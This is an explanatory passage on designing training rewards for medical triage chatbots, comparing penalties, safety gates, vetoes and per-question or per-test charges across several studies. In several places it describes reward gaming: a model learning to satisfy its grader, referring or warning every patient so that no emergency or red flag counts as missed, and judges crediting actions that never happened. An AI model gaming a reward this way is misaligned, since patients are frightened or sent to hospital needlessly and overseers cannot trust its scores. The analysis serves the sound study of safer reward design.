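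*Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* describes a plan for trained experts to watch routine triage at seven centres and record the level they consider correct. These levels may contain fewer mistakes, but they will still reflect the experts' own caution.

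## Penalties and safety gates for missed red flags

A score for the triage level measures only the final advice, but a chatbot can make a dangerous mistake earlier in the conversation. It might never ask a man with a tight chest whether the pain has spread to his back, or it might ignore a red flag he mentions. To catch these mistakes, designers grade the whole conversation against a rubric, a list of criteria that a program or a judge model checks one by one. They must then decide how much a dangerous failure should take off an otherwise good score.

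### Three ways to score a dangerous error

Suppose the man has a torn aorta and mentions that the tightness came on suddenly. The chatbot's reply is polite, clear and well organised, which earns it 2.4 out of 3 points for quality. But the chatbot ignores the sudden onset, which is a red flag (a 3-point penalty), doesn't ask whether the pain has spread (2 points) and tells him to see a GP tomorrow (3 points).

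If the designer subtracts every penalty, the consultation scores 2.4 − 8 = −5.6. Subtracting only the worst penalty gives 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. A safety gate sets the reward to zero if any safety-critical criterion fails, so the consultation scores 0. The table shows how the score changes as the chatbot corrects its errors, assuming its quality score stays at 2.4.

| Remaining errors | Every penalty subtracted | Only the worst subtracted | Safety gate |
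|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the red flag, omits the question, under-triages | −5.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Ignores the red flag, under-triages | −3.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Omits the question but sends him to hospital | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| None | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Subtracting every penalty means that each corrected mistake raises the score, but it can penalize one mistake several times, because a chatbot that ignores a red flag will usually under-triage the patient too. Subtracting only the worst penalty avoids this double counting. A safety gate that requires the chatbot to ask about a patient's back gives it no credit for sending him to hospital if it didn't ask, even though going to hospital could save his life.

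These ties matter because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts with equal rewards. If each of the eight rollouts fails at least one safety-critical criterion, a gate gives them all zero, even if three of them sent the man to hospital.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test built from 5,000 health conversations, subtracts points for errors. Physicians gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10, and a response's score is its net points divided by the total positive points available. A 10-point penalty therefore lowers the score by 0.25 if a rubric has 40 positive points, but by 0.1 if it has 100. Adding positive points for tone or formatting reduces the effect of the same dangerous error on the score.

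HealthBench tests emergency referrals with conversations about people who need emergency care, people who might need it depending on further details, and people who don't. The criteria can therefore penalise both under-triage and over-triage, but a single score across these conversations doesn't show which error a model tends to make.

### A 3-point penalty for missed red flags

Google's *ResidencyRL* describes the most detailed use of such penalties in training. The team used GRPO to train Gemini 3.5 Flash on 57,453 simulated telehealth cases. The same type of model plays the patient, following a script that sets out the illness, medical history and personality. The patient reveals some facts only when asked directly. One patient with swollen lips mentions only "a blood pressure pill", and the model being trained has to ask for its name to learn that it is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous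 swelling.

The 2,583 adversarial cases, which made up 2% of the training mix, were scripted to provoke unsafe behaviour. For example, a patient having a heart attack may play down the symptoms, blame something harmless and argue against going to hospital.

At the end of each consultation, the model submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades everything against the script, and the reward is:

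Reward = quality − penalties

Quality = 3 × (2/9 × diagnosis + 3/9 × management + 1/9 × (history-taking + communication + documentation + style))

Each part of the quality score runs from 0 to 1. The penalties add up, but a cap limits their total to 3, so the reward runs from −3 to 3.

| Error | Penalty | Cases in which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a harmful drug or action | 3 | All |
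| Inventing clinical information | 2 | All |
| Telling the patient the plan meant for the clinician | 2 | All |
| Any other safety problem | 1 | All |
| Under-triage | 3 | Adversarial |
| Missing a red flag | 3 | Adversarial |
| Taking an action that the script forbids | 3 | Adversarial |
| Missing a critical question | 2 | Adversarial |

There are also smaller penalties for technical errors and for very long consultations.

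With the cap, the sample consultation would lose 3 points instead of 8 and score −0.6, the same as if only the worst penalty counted. Once the model has ignored a red flag, under-triaging the patient adds no further penalty. But the 3-point penalty equals the highest possible quality score, so no consultation with a missed red flag can score above zero. This provides much of the protection of a gate and still ranks better consultations above worse ones.

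The team compared the model before and after training on 200 new adversarial cases:

| Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Forbidden action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triage | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Consultations with missed red flags fell by 31%, from 91 to 63. Forbidden actions also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. Under-triage didn't improve, although it carried the largest penalty. One likely reason is that training had few failures to correct, since the untrained model under-triaged only eight of the 200 patients.

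The judge and rubric were the same as in training, so *ResidencyRL* treats these results mainly as evidence that the model learned to satisfy its grader. As a more independent check, doctors compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced which. They judged the trained model's plan safer in 42.3% of pairs and less safe in 3.1%, and called the rest a tie. This comparison measured preference, so it doesn't confirm the 31% figure.

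Rewarding thoroughness can also delay urgent advice. In one of these consultations, a 64-year-old man had lost his speech twice that morning, a warning sign of a stroke. The trained model questioned him for about ten turns before sending him to hospital. The reviewing doctor preferred the history it took to the untrained model's, but asked whether it would be better to send the patient at once in such emergencies.

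### How much the reward charges for over-triage

None of the eight penalties covers over-triage, and the team didn't report how often it happened. The urgency score is the term most likely to fall because of it, and it makes up a fifth of the management score, so it is worth at most 0.2 points. If the judge lowered urgency from 5 to 3 out of 5 because of an unnecessary emergency referral, the model would lose 0.1 points. It could lose up to 0.3 more if the judge also marked down the overall quality of the plan.

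In an adversarial case, under-triage loses 3 points plus up to 0.2 for urgency. If an unnecessary referral loses 0.1, the penalty ratio is about 32 and the referral threshold is about 3%. In ordinary cases, which made up 98% of the training mix, there is no specific penalty for under-triage. The ratio there could be as low as 1 or 2, or about 12 if the judge applied the 1-point penalty for other safety problems. These figures are rough because they depend on the judge's marking, but they suggest that the same model trained under very different penalty ratios that no one chose.

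The urgency scores are weak evidence that over-triage didn't get worse. The share of adversarial consultations scoring at least 4 out of 5 for urgency rose from 90.0% to 96.5%, while under-triage stayed about the same. Fewer unnecessary referrals could explain the rise, but so could clearer instructions about when to seek help. The urgency score isn't a reliable measure of under-triage either. After training, nine consultations were flagged for under-triage but only seven scored below 4 for urgency, so the judge gave at least two of the flagged consultations a 4 or 5.

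In a separate test on 299 clinician-designed cases, the safety scale explicitly rated an unnecessary emergency referral as safe, at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is reasonable if safety means avoiding direct harm to the patient, but a high safety score then does not measure over-triage. The test also used criteria written for individual cases, at least one of which penalised urgent referral for long-standing symptoms.

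### Why free referrals lead to constant escalation

If a reward function subtracts R for a miss and nothing for an unnecessary referral, the referral threshold is 0 / (0 + R) = 0. The best policy is then to send everyone to hospital, however small their risk.

The table applies a 3-point penalty for each miss to the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have an emergency.

| Policy | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary referrals | Total if referrals are free | Total at 0.1 per unnecessary referral | Total at 3 per unnecessary referral |
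|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 80 | 0 | −240 | −240 | −240 |
| Sparing | 40 | 50 | −120 | −125 | −270 |
| Cautious | 8 | 230 | −24 | −47 | −714 |
| Refer everybody | 0 | 920 | 0 | −92 | −2,760 |

When referrals carry no penalty, referring everyone gets a perfect score, and raising the penalty for a miss only increases that policy's advantage. A penalty of 0.1 per unnecessary referral makes the cautious policy best, and a penalty of 3 makes referring nobody best.

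GRPO's rescaling doesn't close this loophole. If referrals lose no points and the man is well, every rollout for his case gets the same reward whether or not it refers him, so training never discourages referral. Deducting even 0.1 points per referral can overcorrect, because the rescaling can make that deduction count as much as the 3-point penalty and so move the referral threshold from zero to one half.

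A penalty for missed red flags creates a similar loophole. If the chatbot warns every patient about heart attacks, torn aortas and blood clots, a judge can hardly penalize it for missing one. But the warnings may frighten patients, who may also stop taking them seriously.

The model in *ResidencyRL* doesn't seem to have learned to escalate every case, because its under-triage rate would then have been close to zero. Its training cases included patients with acne, hair loss and questions about travel, and it would have lost urgency points for sending them to an emergency department. A smaller shift towards over-triage would be harder to notice. Chen and colleagues could detect one in their GP simulation only because they counted both under-triage and over-triage.

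### Counting only the worst violation

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, adapted the method to first interviews with psychiatric patients. They trained a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and put the penalties into two groups. Only the largest penalty in each group counts, so that related failures aren't charged twice:

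Reward = 3 × quality − largest general penalty − largest adversarial penalty − technical errors

In the general group, the penalty is 3 for recommending an unsafe treatment and 2 for inventing information, revealing the plan too early or settling on a diagnosis too soon. In the adversarial group, the penalty is 2 for missing a red flag or crossing a professional boundary, and 1.5 for under-triage or missing a critical question.

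Under these rules the sample consultation loses 2 points and ends with 0.4, or with −1.6 if the judge also decides that the chatbot settled on a diagnosis too soon. A consultation with a missed red flag can still earn up to 1 point, more than a safe consultation with a quality score below one third. Good manners and tidy notes can therefore partly offset a dangerous omission. The 3-point penalty in *ResidencyRL* prevents this.

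On 256 adversarial cases, under-triage fell from 78 (30.5%) to 33 (12.9%), missed red flags from 28 (10.9%) to 16 (6.2%) and unsafe treatments from 16 (6.2%) to 2 (0.8%). The penalty was half the one *ResidencyRL* used, but this doesn't show that a smaller penalty works better, because the models and patients were different and the psychiatric model had much more room to improve.

None of the eight penalties or three error rates covers unnecessary escalation. A model that sent every patient to emergency psychiatric care would have had no under-triage. The trained model didn't do this, since it still under-triaged 33 cases, but it may have reduced under-triage partly by escalating more patients who didn't need it. In psychiatry, unnecessary escalation can lead to a visit from the police or a hospital stay against the patient's will.

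The automated scores may also overstate the improvement, because the judge came from the same model family as the judge used in training. On 127 ordinary interviews, the gain on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.270 with the Gemini judge but 0.165 with an OpenAI judge. Still, when 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 others graded the transcripts, the trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 pairs.

Many of the remaining failures involved patients who hid a crisis behind a physical complaint, for example by mentioning a way to kill themselves in the middle of a routine story. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's answers could block an unsafe prescription but couldn't detect a question the model never asked. They suggest a checklist that keeps the consultation open until the model has asked every mandatory safety question. This safety gate wouldn't depend on what the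 model had learned.

### Vetoes and gates

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, reject a simple weighted sum because high scores for other qualities can offset a catastrophic error. In their training method, a judge model scores each of the chatbot's replies from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy. The reward is normally the weighted average of these scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Safety has a weight of 1 out of a total of 6.2, so a reply with the worst possible safety score and perfect scores for everything else would average 0.68.

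A veto prevents this by setting the reward to −1 if the safety score is negative, whatever the other scores are. If reasoning or accuracy is negative, the reward is −0.75. There is no veto for poor information-gathering, so a reply that fails to ask about a red flag could still earn 0.74 if the judge found nothing else wrong with it.

The veto also makes the reward very sensitive to small changes in the judge's safety score. An otherwise perfect reply earns 0.84 if that score is 0 and −1 if it is −1, so a single step on the judge's scale changes the reward by 1.84 out of a total range of 2.

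Training with this reward and a memory of successful past consultations raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's emergency referrals from 45.4 to 54.4. Without the rewards for individual replies, the score was 51.2. Dropping those rewards removes all eight quality scores along with the veto, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the veto contributed.

Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, applies a gate to whole tasks in a simulated emergency department, where an AI model reads records, orders tests and arranges transfers. There are 195 tasks with 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. The reward is:

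Reward = 0 if any safety-critical criterion fails

Reward = criteria satisfied / total criteria otherwise

One typical criterion applies when a patient's symptoms could mean either a heart attack or a torn aorta. Blood thinners are a standard treatment for a heart attack but can kill a patient whose aorta is tearing, so the model must not order them until a tear has been ruled out.

Dent did not train a model with this reward. Instead, two existing models, both since superseded, attempted every task three times.

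| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed a safety-critical criterion | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Runs that satisfied every criterion | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Multi-step runs that satisfied every criterion | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |

When Claude cleared the gate, it satisfied 87% of the criteria on average. On multi-step tasks, both models often met about half of the criteria but nearly always failed a safety-critical one. Training on these tasks would be slow, because if 2% of rollouts cleared the gate, 85% of groups of eight would contain only zero rewards.

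Gates become harder to pass as designers add criteria. If a model meets each safety-critical criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a gate with five criteria in 77% of runs and a gate with ten in 60%. The tasks in *HealthCraft* that focus on safety judgements have about five safety-critical criteria each.

A separate AI model acted as judge for nearly two-thirds of the criteria. Dent checked 264 of its verdicts, covering 44 of those criteria, against a log of what the tested models had done, and found 63 disagreements. In 46 of them, the judge had credited a model with an action that didn't appear in the log. Five of the six disagreements about safety-critical criteria were of this kind. In training, wrongly crediting a model on a safety-critical criterion would let a dangerous rollout through the gate and reinforce it.

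If a judge made the opposite mistake and wrongly failed 3% of safety-critical criteria, 14% of faultless runs on a task with five such criteria would earn nothing. The log is more reliable than a judge, but an early version of the log check gave a model credit for attempting an order when the model had never filled in the form correctly.

Software bugs can have the same effect. Dent found six in an earlier version of the test, including one that made some safety-critical criteria impossible to satisfy. A gate gives any task with such a criterion zero reward, however well the model performs. After the fixes, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546 and Claude's fell from 0.730 to 0.634.

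### Criteria that reward restraint

Adding criteria that reward restraint can keep a model from escalating everything. Most of the original tasks in *HealthCraft* require action, so Dent added ten in which the right decision is not to do something, such as scan the head of a child with a minor injury. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 satisfied 92.9% of the criteria in these tasks, and 96.2% of those that forbid an action.

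These high rates make the criteria a weak training signal. If each rollout satisfies a criterion 96.2% of the time, all eight rollouts satisfy it in about 73% of groups, and the criterion doesn't affect what the model learns from those groups. A model can also satisfy "did not order a scan" by doing nothing. Dent warns that a model rewarded this way might learn to avoid the listed actions without getting better at judging when a patient needs them.

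Models often fail a few criteria, though the average doesn't show it. In four of six runs, they started an insulin infusion for a patient whose blood had become acidic after heavy drinking and too little food. His blood sugar was normal, and insulin could have made it dangerously low. In two of six runs, they ordered a clot-dissolving drug for a patient whose stroke-like symptoms came from low blood sugar. For each of these patients, some rollouts would include the error and others would not, which could provide a training signal.

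A high pass rate before training is a poor reason to leave out the easy criteria, because they could still be useful later. If the penalties for missed red flags led a model to scan everyone, it would begin to fail the criteria that forbid unnecessary scans, and the lost reward would discourage it from over-scanning.

### Gates or trade-offs

Dent defends the gate by arguing that emergency medicine "tolerates no tradeoff between a lethal error and an otherwise competent performance". This is a good argument against letting politeness or complete notes make up for a missed heart attack. It is less convincing when applied to the decision to refer, which trades a small chance of saving a patient against a large chance of wasting the patient's time and the hospital's resources.

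A gate doesn't avoid this trade. Suppose a rubric has N criteria, a missed emergency triggers the gate, and an unnecessary referral fails one ordinary criterion. If everything else is perfect, keeping the patient at home earns 1 if they are well and 0 if they have an emergency. Referral earns 1 if they have an emergency and 1 − 1/N if they are well. Referral has the higher expected reward when:

p > (1 − p) / N, or p > 1 / (N + 1)

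The cost ratio is therefore N, the number of criteria. With 11 criteria, the threshold is 8.3%, so the man with the 8% risk stays at home. Adding a twelfth criterion, even one about spelling, lowers the threshold to 7.7%, so he goes to hospital.

If no criterion covers over-triage, the referral threshold is zero and the model should refer everyone. If over-triage also triggers the gate, both errors earn zero. The reward then treats them as equally bad, so the threshold returns to one half, as with a correctness reward.

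A gate works best for rules that a careful model can always follow, such as never inventing a test result or always asking a mandatory question about red flags. But unless it refers everyone to hospital, a careful model will occasionally keep a patient at home who turns out to have an emergency, even if it asked every relevant question and the risk was below any threshold doctors would accept. A gate based on the outcome would give that consultation the same zero as a careless one. Any gate on referral should instead depend on what the model knew or could have found out by asking.

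For the referral decision itself, separate penalties for the two errors are easier to control. With a 3-point penalty for a miss and a chosen cost ratio of 20, an unnecessary referral should carry a penalty of 0.15 points. A training algorithm that preserves the ratio would then set the referral threshold at 4.8%, however many other criteria the rubric contained. The 3-point penalty would also prevent good marks elsewhere from making up for a missed emergency, as it does in *ResidencyRL*.

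Penalties have a weakness too, since someone has to choose the numbers and may choose them badly. For rules without exceptions, a gate doesn't require that choice, and extra criteria about style can't dilute it. It is still unclear which approach produces safer models. Dent leaves a direct comparison of hard and soft gates in training to future work.

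## Charging for questions and tests

A penalty for missed red flags encourages a chatbot to ask more questions but gives it no incentive to stop. The man with warning signs of a stroke answered questions for about ten turns before the model told him to go to hospital. A penalty for each question or test adds that incentive, but someone then has to decide how much an answer is worth.

### When another question is worth asking

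Like a test, a question is worthwhile only if the answer could change the advice and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information.

The man with the tight chest has an 8% risk of an emergency, and the cost ratio is 20. With no further information he should go to hospital, which has an expected cost of 0.92 (counting an unnecessary referral as 1). Suppose the chatbot could ask whether the tightness gets worse when he climbs stairs, and that 70% of men with an emergency would say yes, compared with 20% of men without one (both percentages are invented).

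| Answer | Share of men | Risk after the answer | Best advice | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 23.3% | Go to hospital | 0.184 |
| No | 76% | 3.2% | Stay at home | 0.480 |

The expected cost falls to 0.664, so the question is worth up to 0.256, or about a quarter of the cost of an unnecessary referral. Among 1,000 such men, asking it spares 736 well men a trip to hospital but leaves 24 of the 80 emergencies at home. Those 24 are acceptable only if the ratio of 20 is right. At a ratio above about 31, even a man who says no should go to hospital, so the question is worth nothing. At a ratio of 10, a man who wasn't asked would stay at home, and the question is worth 0.376 because a yes would send him to hospital.

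The charge in a training reward has to be on the same scale as the penalties. If a miss is penalized 3 points and an unnecessary referral 0.15, the question about stairs is worth 0.038 points, so it is worth asking at a charge of 0.03 but not at 0.05.

This calculation covers only the next question. Two questions can be useless separately but useful together, so finding the best sequence means working backwards from every possible set of answers.

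### Three simulated tasks with a charge per question

Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best sequence exactly. In one, the model handles a request to renew a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In another, it investigates chest or abdominal pain. In the third, it chooses no dose, a reduced dose or a full dose of an anticoagulant for a patient at risk of both clots and bleeding.

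Each simulated patient has a hidden condition and a fixed set of yes-or-no findings: 12 in the renewal task, 18 in the pain task and 6 in the dosing task. At each turn the model either asks about one finding or commits to a final action. The reward is:

Reward = U(condition, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

U is the utility matrix, a table that scores every combination of hidden condition and final action. Murphy and Saenz set these scores by hand and don't print the full table, but their sample dialogues imply two of the entries. For a high-risk patient in the pain task, emergency treatment scores 0.95 and ordinary admission scores 0.20. The gap of 0.75 equals the charge for 25 questions, which is more questions than the task contains.

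The best policy for the pain task asks an average of 3.9 questions. For one patient with chest pain, it asks about troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), the ECG, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure, then chooses emergency treatment and receives a reward of 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83.

### Fewer questions and a higher average reward

Murphy and Saenz first used ordinary GRPO with this reward to train MedGemma-4B, a medical model with four billion parameters. On 60 new cases in the pain task, the average value rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but on high-risk cases it fell from 0.160 to 0.098, and the average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. In six of twelve attempts on one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the trained model asked a single question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17. The best policy earned 0.83.

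Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so the fall in high-risk value comes from repeated attempts at the same two patients. Murphy and Saenz treat that fall as an illustration. The fall in the number of questions is firmer evidence because it covers all 60 cases and occurred in all three training runs.

Unlike a correctness reward, this reward already distinguished outcomes by severity. It also favoured asking more, since the highest-reward policy asked 3.9 questions, but training didn't find that policy.

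One possible reason is that the saving from fewer questions outweighs the fall in high-risk value in the average. Asking 0.7 fewer questions saves about 0.02 per case, more than half of the total gain of 0.034. The fall in high-risk value took only 0.002 off the average, because high-risk patients made up one case in 30.

Group normalisation may have made this worse, though this is an inference that Murphy and Saenz didn't test. Their Appendix A lists groups of eight rollouts and the GRPO trainer from TRL, an open-source library, but doesn't mention whether the trainer divided rewards by each group's standard deviation. Suppose it did, and all eight rollouts admitted a high-risk patient, four after one question and four after two. The division would magnify the 0.03 difference in reward until asking one fewer question counted as much as choosing the right treatment.

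### Two ways to encourage questions

Murphy and Saenz then tried adding a credit for reducing uncertainty about the hidden condition. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the condition is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely:

Credit for a question = entropy before the answer − entropy after the answer

Training reward = U − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total credit

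The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the credit and was 0.2 for the pain task. Murphy and Saenz left the credit out when they tested the model, so the model couldn't raise its test score just by collecting credit. They call the method credit assignment, but the total credit applies to the whole dialogue, so the training signal still doesn't show which question helped.

Another variant trained the model to ask and to decide in separate phases. In the asking phase, the model could only ask questions and earned reward for findings that made the patient's condition easier to identify. In the deciding phase, it chose an action based on those findings, and its reward was that action's utility.

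| Training, pain task | Average value | High-risk value | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The uncertainty credit restored high-risk value only to about its level before training, and the model still asked high-risk patients fewer than two questions on average. The 35 moderate-risk cases give better evidence that the credit helped. Murphy and Saenz counted a case as solved if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. The model solved 38% of the moderate-risk cases after outcome-only training and 67% with the credit.

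At step 40, the model trained in separate phases solved both high-risk cases, but the share of benign cases it solved had fallen from 48% to 4% because it kept asking patients unnecessary questions. By step 60, the high-risk advantage had disappeared and the model was asking even more questions. Murphy and Saenz ran this variant only once, and they picked step 40 by looking at the test cases, which makes that result look better than it is.

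### How large the credit should be

In the dosing task, where the best policy asks an average of 2.8 questions, Murphy and Saenz varied the size of the credit.

| λ | Questions per case | Dialogues with one question | Average value | Value for patients at high risk of clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
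| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33. At λ = 0.1, this adds 0.033 to the reward, which just offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking. At λ = 0.2, it adds 0.066, so asking increases the net reward even if the answer doesn't improve the dose, and the model asked too many questions. In the pain task, the model asked too few questions at the same setting.

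Murphy and Saenz consider 0.1 the best calibrated setting because its average number of questions is close to the best policy's. But 62% of the dialogues at that setting contained only one question, so the rest must have averaged more than five. The average value was also lower than with no credit.

The model did best for patients at high risk of clots when it asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz attribute the similar result at λ = 0 to aggressive treatment based on little information. A model that gives everyone a full dose will do well on patients who need one, just as a model that refers everyone misses no emergencies. Giving everyone a full dose harms the patients who bleed, but most of them are not included in this column.

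A more basic flaw of rewarding certainty is that it also rewards questions that can't change the advice. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk of an emergency and a question would move it to either 80% or 20%. At a cost ratio of 20 he should go to hospital whatever he answers, so the question is useless. But it reduces entropy by 0.19 and, at λ = 0.2, earns a credit of 0.039, more than the 0.03 charge. The question about stairs could change the advice to the first man, but it reduces entropy by an average of only 0.04 and earns 0.008. The credit would therefore encourage a model to keep questioning a patient who should already be on the way to hospital.

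Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that reducing uncertainty isn't the same as improving a decision. They suggest rewarding a question for the expected harm it avoids or for its chance of changing the best action.

### Training on worked examples first

Developers usually train a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz did this for the renewal task. The task's test set contained seven high-risk requests.

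| Training, renewal task | Average value | High-risk value | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Worked examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Worked examples, then outcome only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Worked examples, then uncertainty credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The worked examples made the model more careful with high-risk requests but also led it to over-investigate harmless ones, which lowered its average. Reinforcement learning removed many of those needless questions, along with much of the care with high-risk requests. The uncertainty credit delayed this loss of care but didn't prevent it. At an early checkpoint, high-risk value was still 0.205 with the credit but had already fallen to −0.007 with outcome-only training.

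In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the training data for the pain task. They tested the resulting model on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. Its average value was a respectable 0.337 overall, but its average on the high-risk cases was −0.285. It still solved every high-risk case at least once in 12 attempts, so there were good answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

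Training with the uncertainty credit raised high-risk value to 0.092, and training in separate phases raised it to 0.040. Both methods avoided some of the worst outcomes but solved only 14% and 36% of the high-risk cases, respectively. Training in separate phases also reduced the share of benign cases solved from 92% to 16%. When Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk examples, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any attempt, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reinforce.

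These experiments used one small model and invented patients, and no clinician checked the utility scores. Murphy and Saenz repeated only the main comparison in the pain task, between outcome-only training and the uncertainty credit.

### Charging real prices for tests

A flat charge makes sense for questions, which all take about the same time, but tests vary far more in price and risk. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses real prices in a benchmark that Microsoft built from 304 difficult published cases. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. The team used these costs to compare systems and set budgets, not to train a model.

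OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. The team also had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenged expensive tests. A low-cost version of this panel reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,396, while the most accurate version reached 85.5% at $7,184. The difference is about $85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. The accuracy score counts all correct diagnoses equally, although that much could be worth spending to identify a torn aorta but not a harmless rash.

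Nori and colleagues found that o3 on its own chose seemingly reasonable tests that gave little information for their price. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed that he had with a blood test, and spent $795.

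Every patient in the benchmark was seriously ill, so it couldn't measure how often a system would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 400 cases of real emergency patients with chest pain, showing the models an estimated price for each test. Of these cases, 139 involved a heart attack, aortic dissection or another time-critical condition, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of them. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest overall accuracy and the lowest median cost, $105, but it missed 42 of the 139. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a median cost of $374 and missed 34, though a difference of eight patients may be due to chance. Models that spent more didn't always miss fewer cases, as gpt-oss-20b had a median cost of $425 and missed 52.

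One common mistake was to stop after a single reassuring result. Once a normal troponin seemed to rule out a heart attack, models often did not order the CT scan that could have shown a torn aorta or a clot in the lung. Penalizing each test would discourage that scan even more, unless the penalty for missing those conditions was large enough.

All of these patients had been admitted to hospital, so this benchmark can't measure needless testing in healthy people either. It also charges a model for requesting tests that the patient's doctors never ordered, even though it returns no result for them. A model trained on these charges could learn to copy the original doctors' choices even when another test would have been reasonable.

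### Charging every test the same

Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, did put a charge into training. Their method, SIFT, uses GRPO and rewards a model for finding important evidence as well as for the right diagnosis. A language model first gives every finding in the patient's record a weight from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (decisive). In most of their training runs, the reward was:

Reward = correct × (0.5 + share of weighted evidence found) − 0.05 × steps / 7

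"Correct" is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and a consultation can last at most seven steps. Each step therefore lowers the reward by about 0.007, whether the model takes a temperature or orders a CT scan. In one case, a gallstone blocking the gut, the weights add up to 16. A finding with a weight of 1, which marks weak support for the diagnosis, adds 0.063 to the reward for a correct answer, enough to offset the penalty for almost nine steps. The seven-step limit therefore restrains testing far more than the penalty does.

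The weights also depend on how well a finding confirms the final diagnosis, and normal findings usually get 0. If the man with the tight chest had a strained muscle, a normal scan of his aorta would probably get 0, even though it ruled out the condition most likely to kill him. SIFT could therefore teach a model to look for findings that confirm the diagnosis and neglect to rule out dangerous alternatives.

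SIFT improved accuracy in all four comparisons, by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. On hospital cases of abdominal disease, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 48.0% to 54.1%. But for pancreatitis, that model scored 35%, the lowest of any model tested. Li and colleagues suggest that the method works less well when a diagnosis depends on a combination of findings rather than a single decisive one.

Another problem was that the simulated patient often invented a result when the model ordered a test that wasn't in the record. In 16 runs of a mercury-poisoning case, it gave blood levels ranging from normal to dangerously high. When it refused to invent results, the model had too little information to learn from. A model can't learn what a test is worth from made-up results, however carefully the designer sets the charge.

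*MedAction* rewards a test for its effect on the model's own progress towards a diagnosis rather than for appearing in the patient's record, because those records contain redundant tests and omit reasonable alternatives.

Chen and colleagues used an adjustable penalty to cap the average cost of tests in their GP simulation, where physical examinations were free. Because the cap applies to the average, the model can spend more on a patient with worrying symptoms if it spends less on others.

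### Charging for treatment

Leaving out a charge can also lead to over-treatment. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used the records of intensive-care patients to train policies for treating sepsis, setting ventilators and adjusting dialysis. Their method, medR, uses language models to write a reward of this form:

Reward = improvement in the patient's condition − λ × cost of the treatment

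Without the second term, a policy can earn reward by giving large doses that improve a patient's measurements for a few hours but cause harm later. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained with older, hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than medR's policies.

The older rewards differed from medR's in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the treatment charge. One of the measures that favoured medR also subtracts points for higher doses, which gives an advantage to a policy trained to use less treatment. The team evaluated every policy on past records, so it is unknown whether patients would have done better on the lower doses. A charge that is too high could teach a policy to withhold drugs that a patient in septic shock needs.

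### Making stopping a separate decision

A designer can also have a separate program decide when to stop testing. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) trained one to estimate the chance that a model's current diagnosis was wrong. If the chance is low enough, the program accepts the diagnosis. Otherwise it lets the model run its next test or, after a set number of tests, passes the patient to a clinician.

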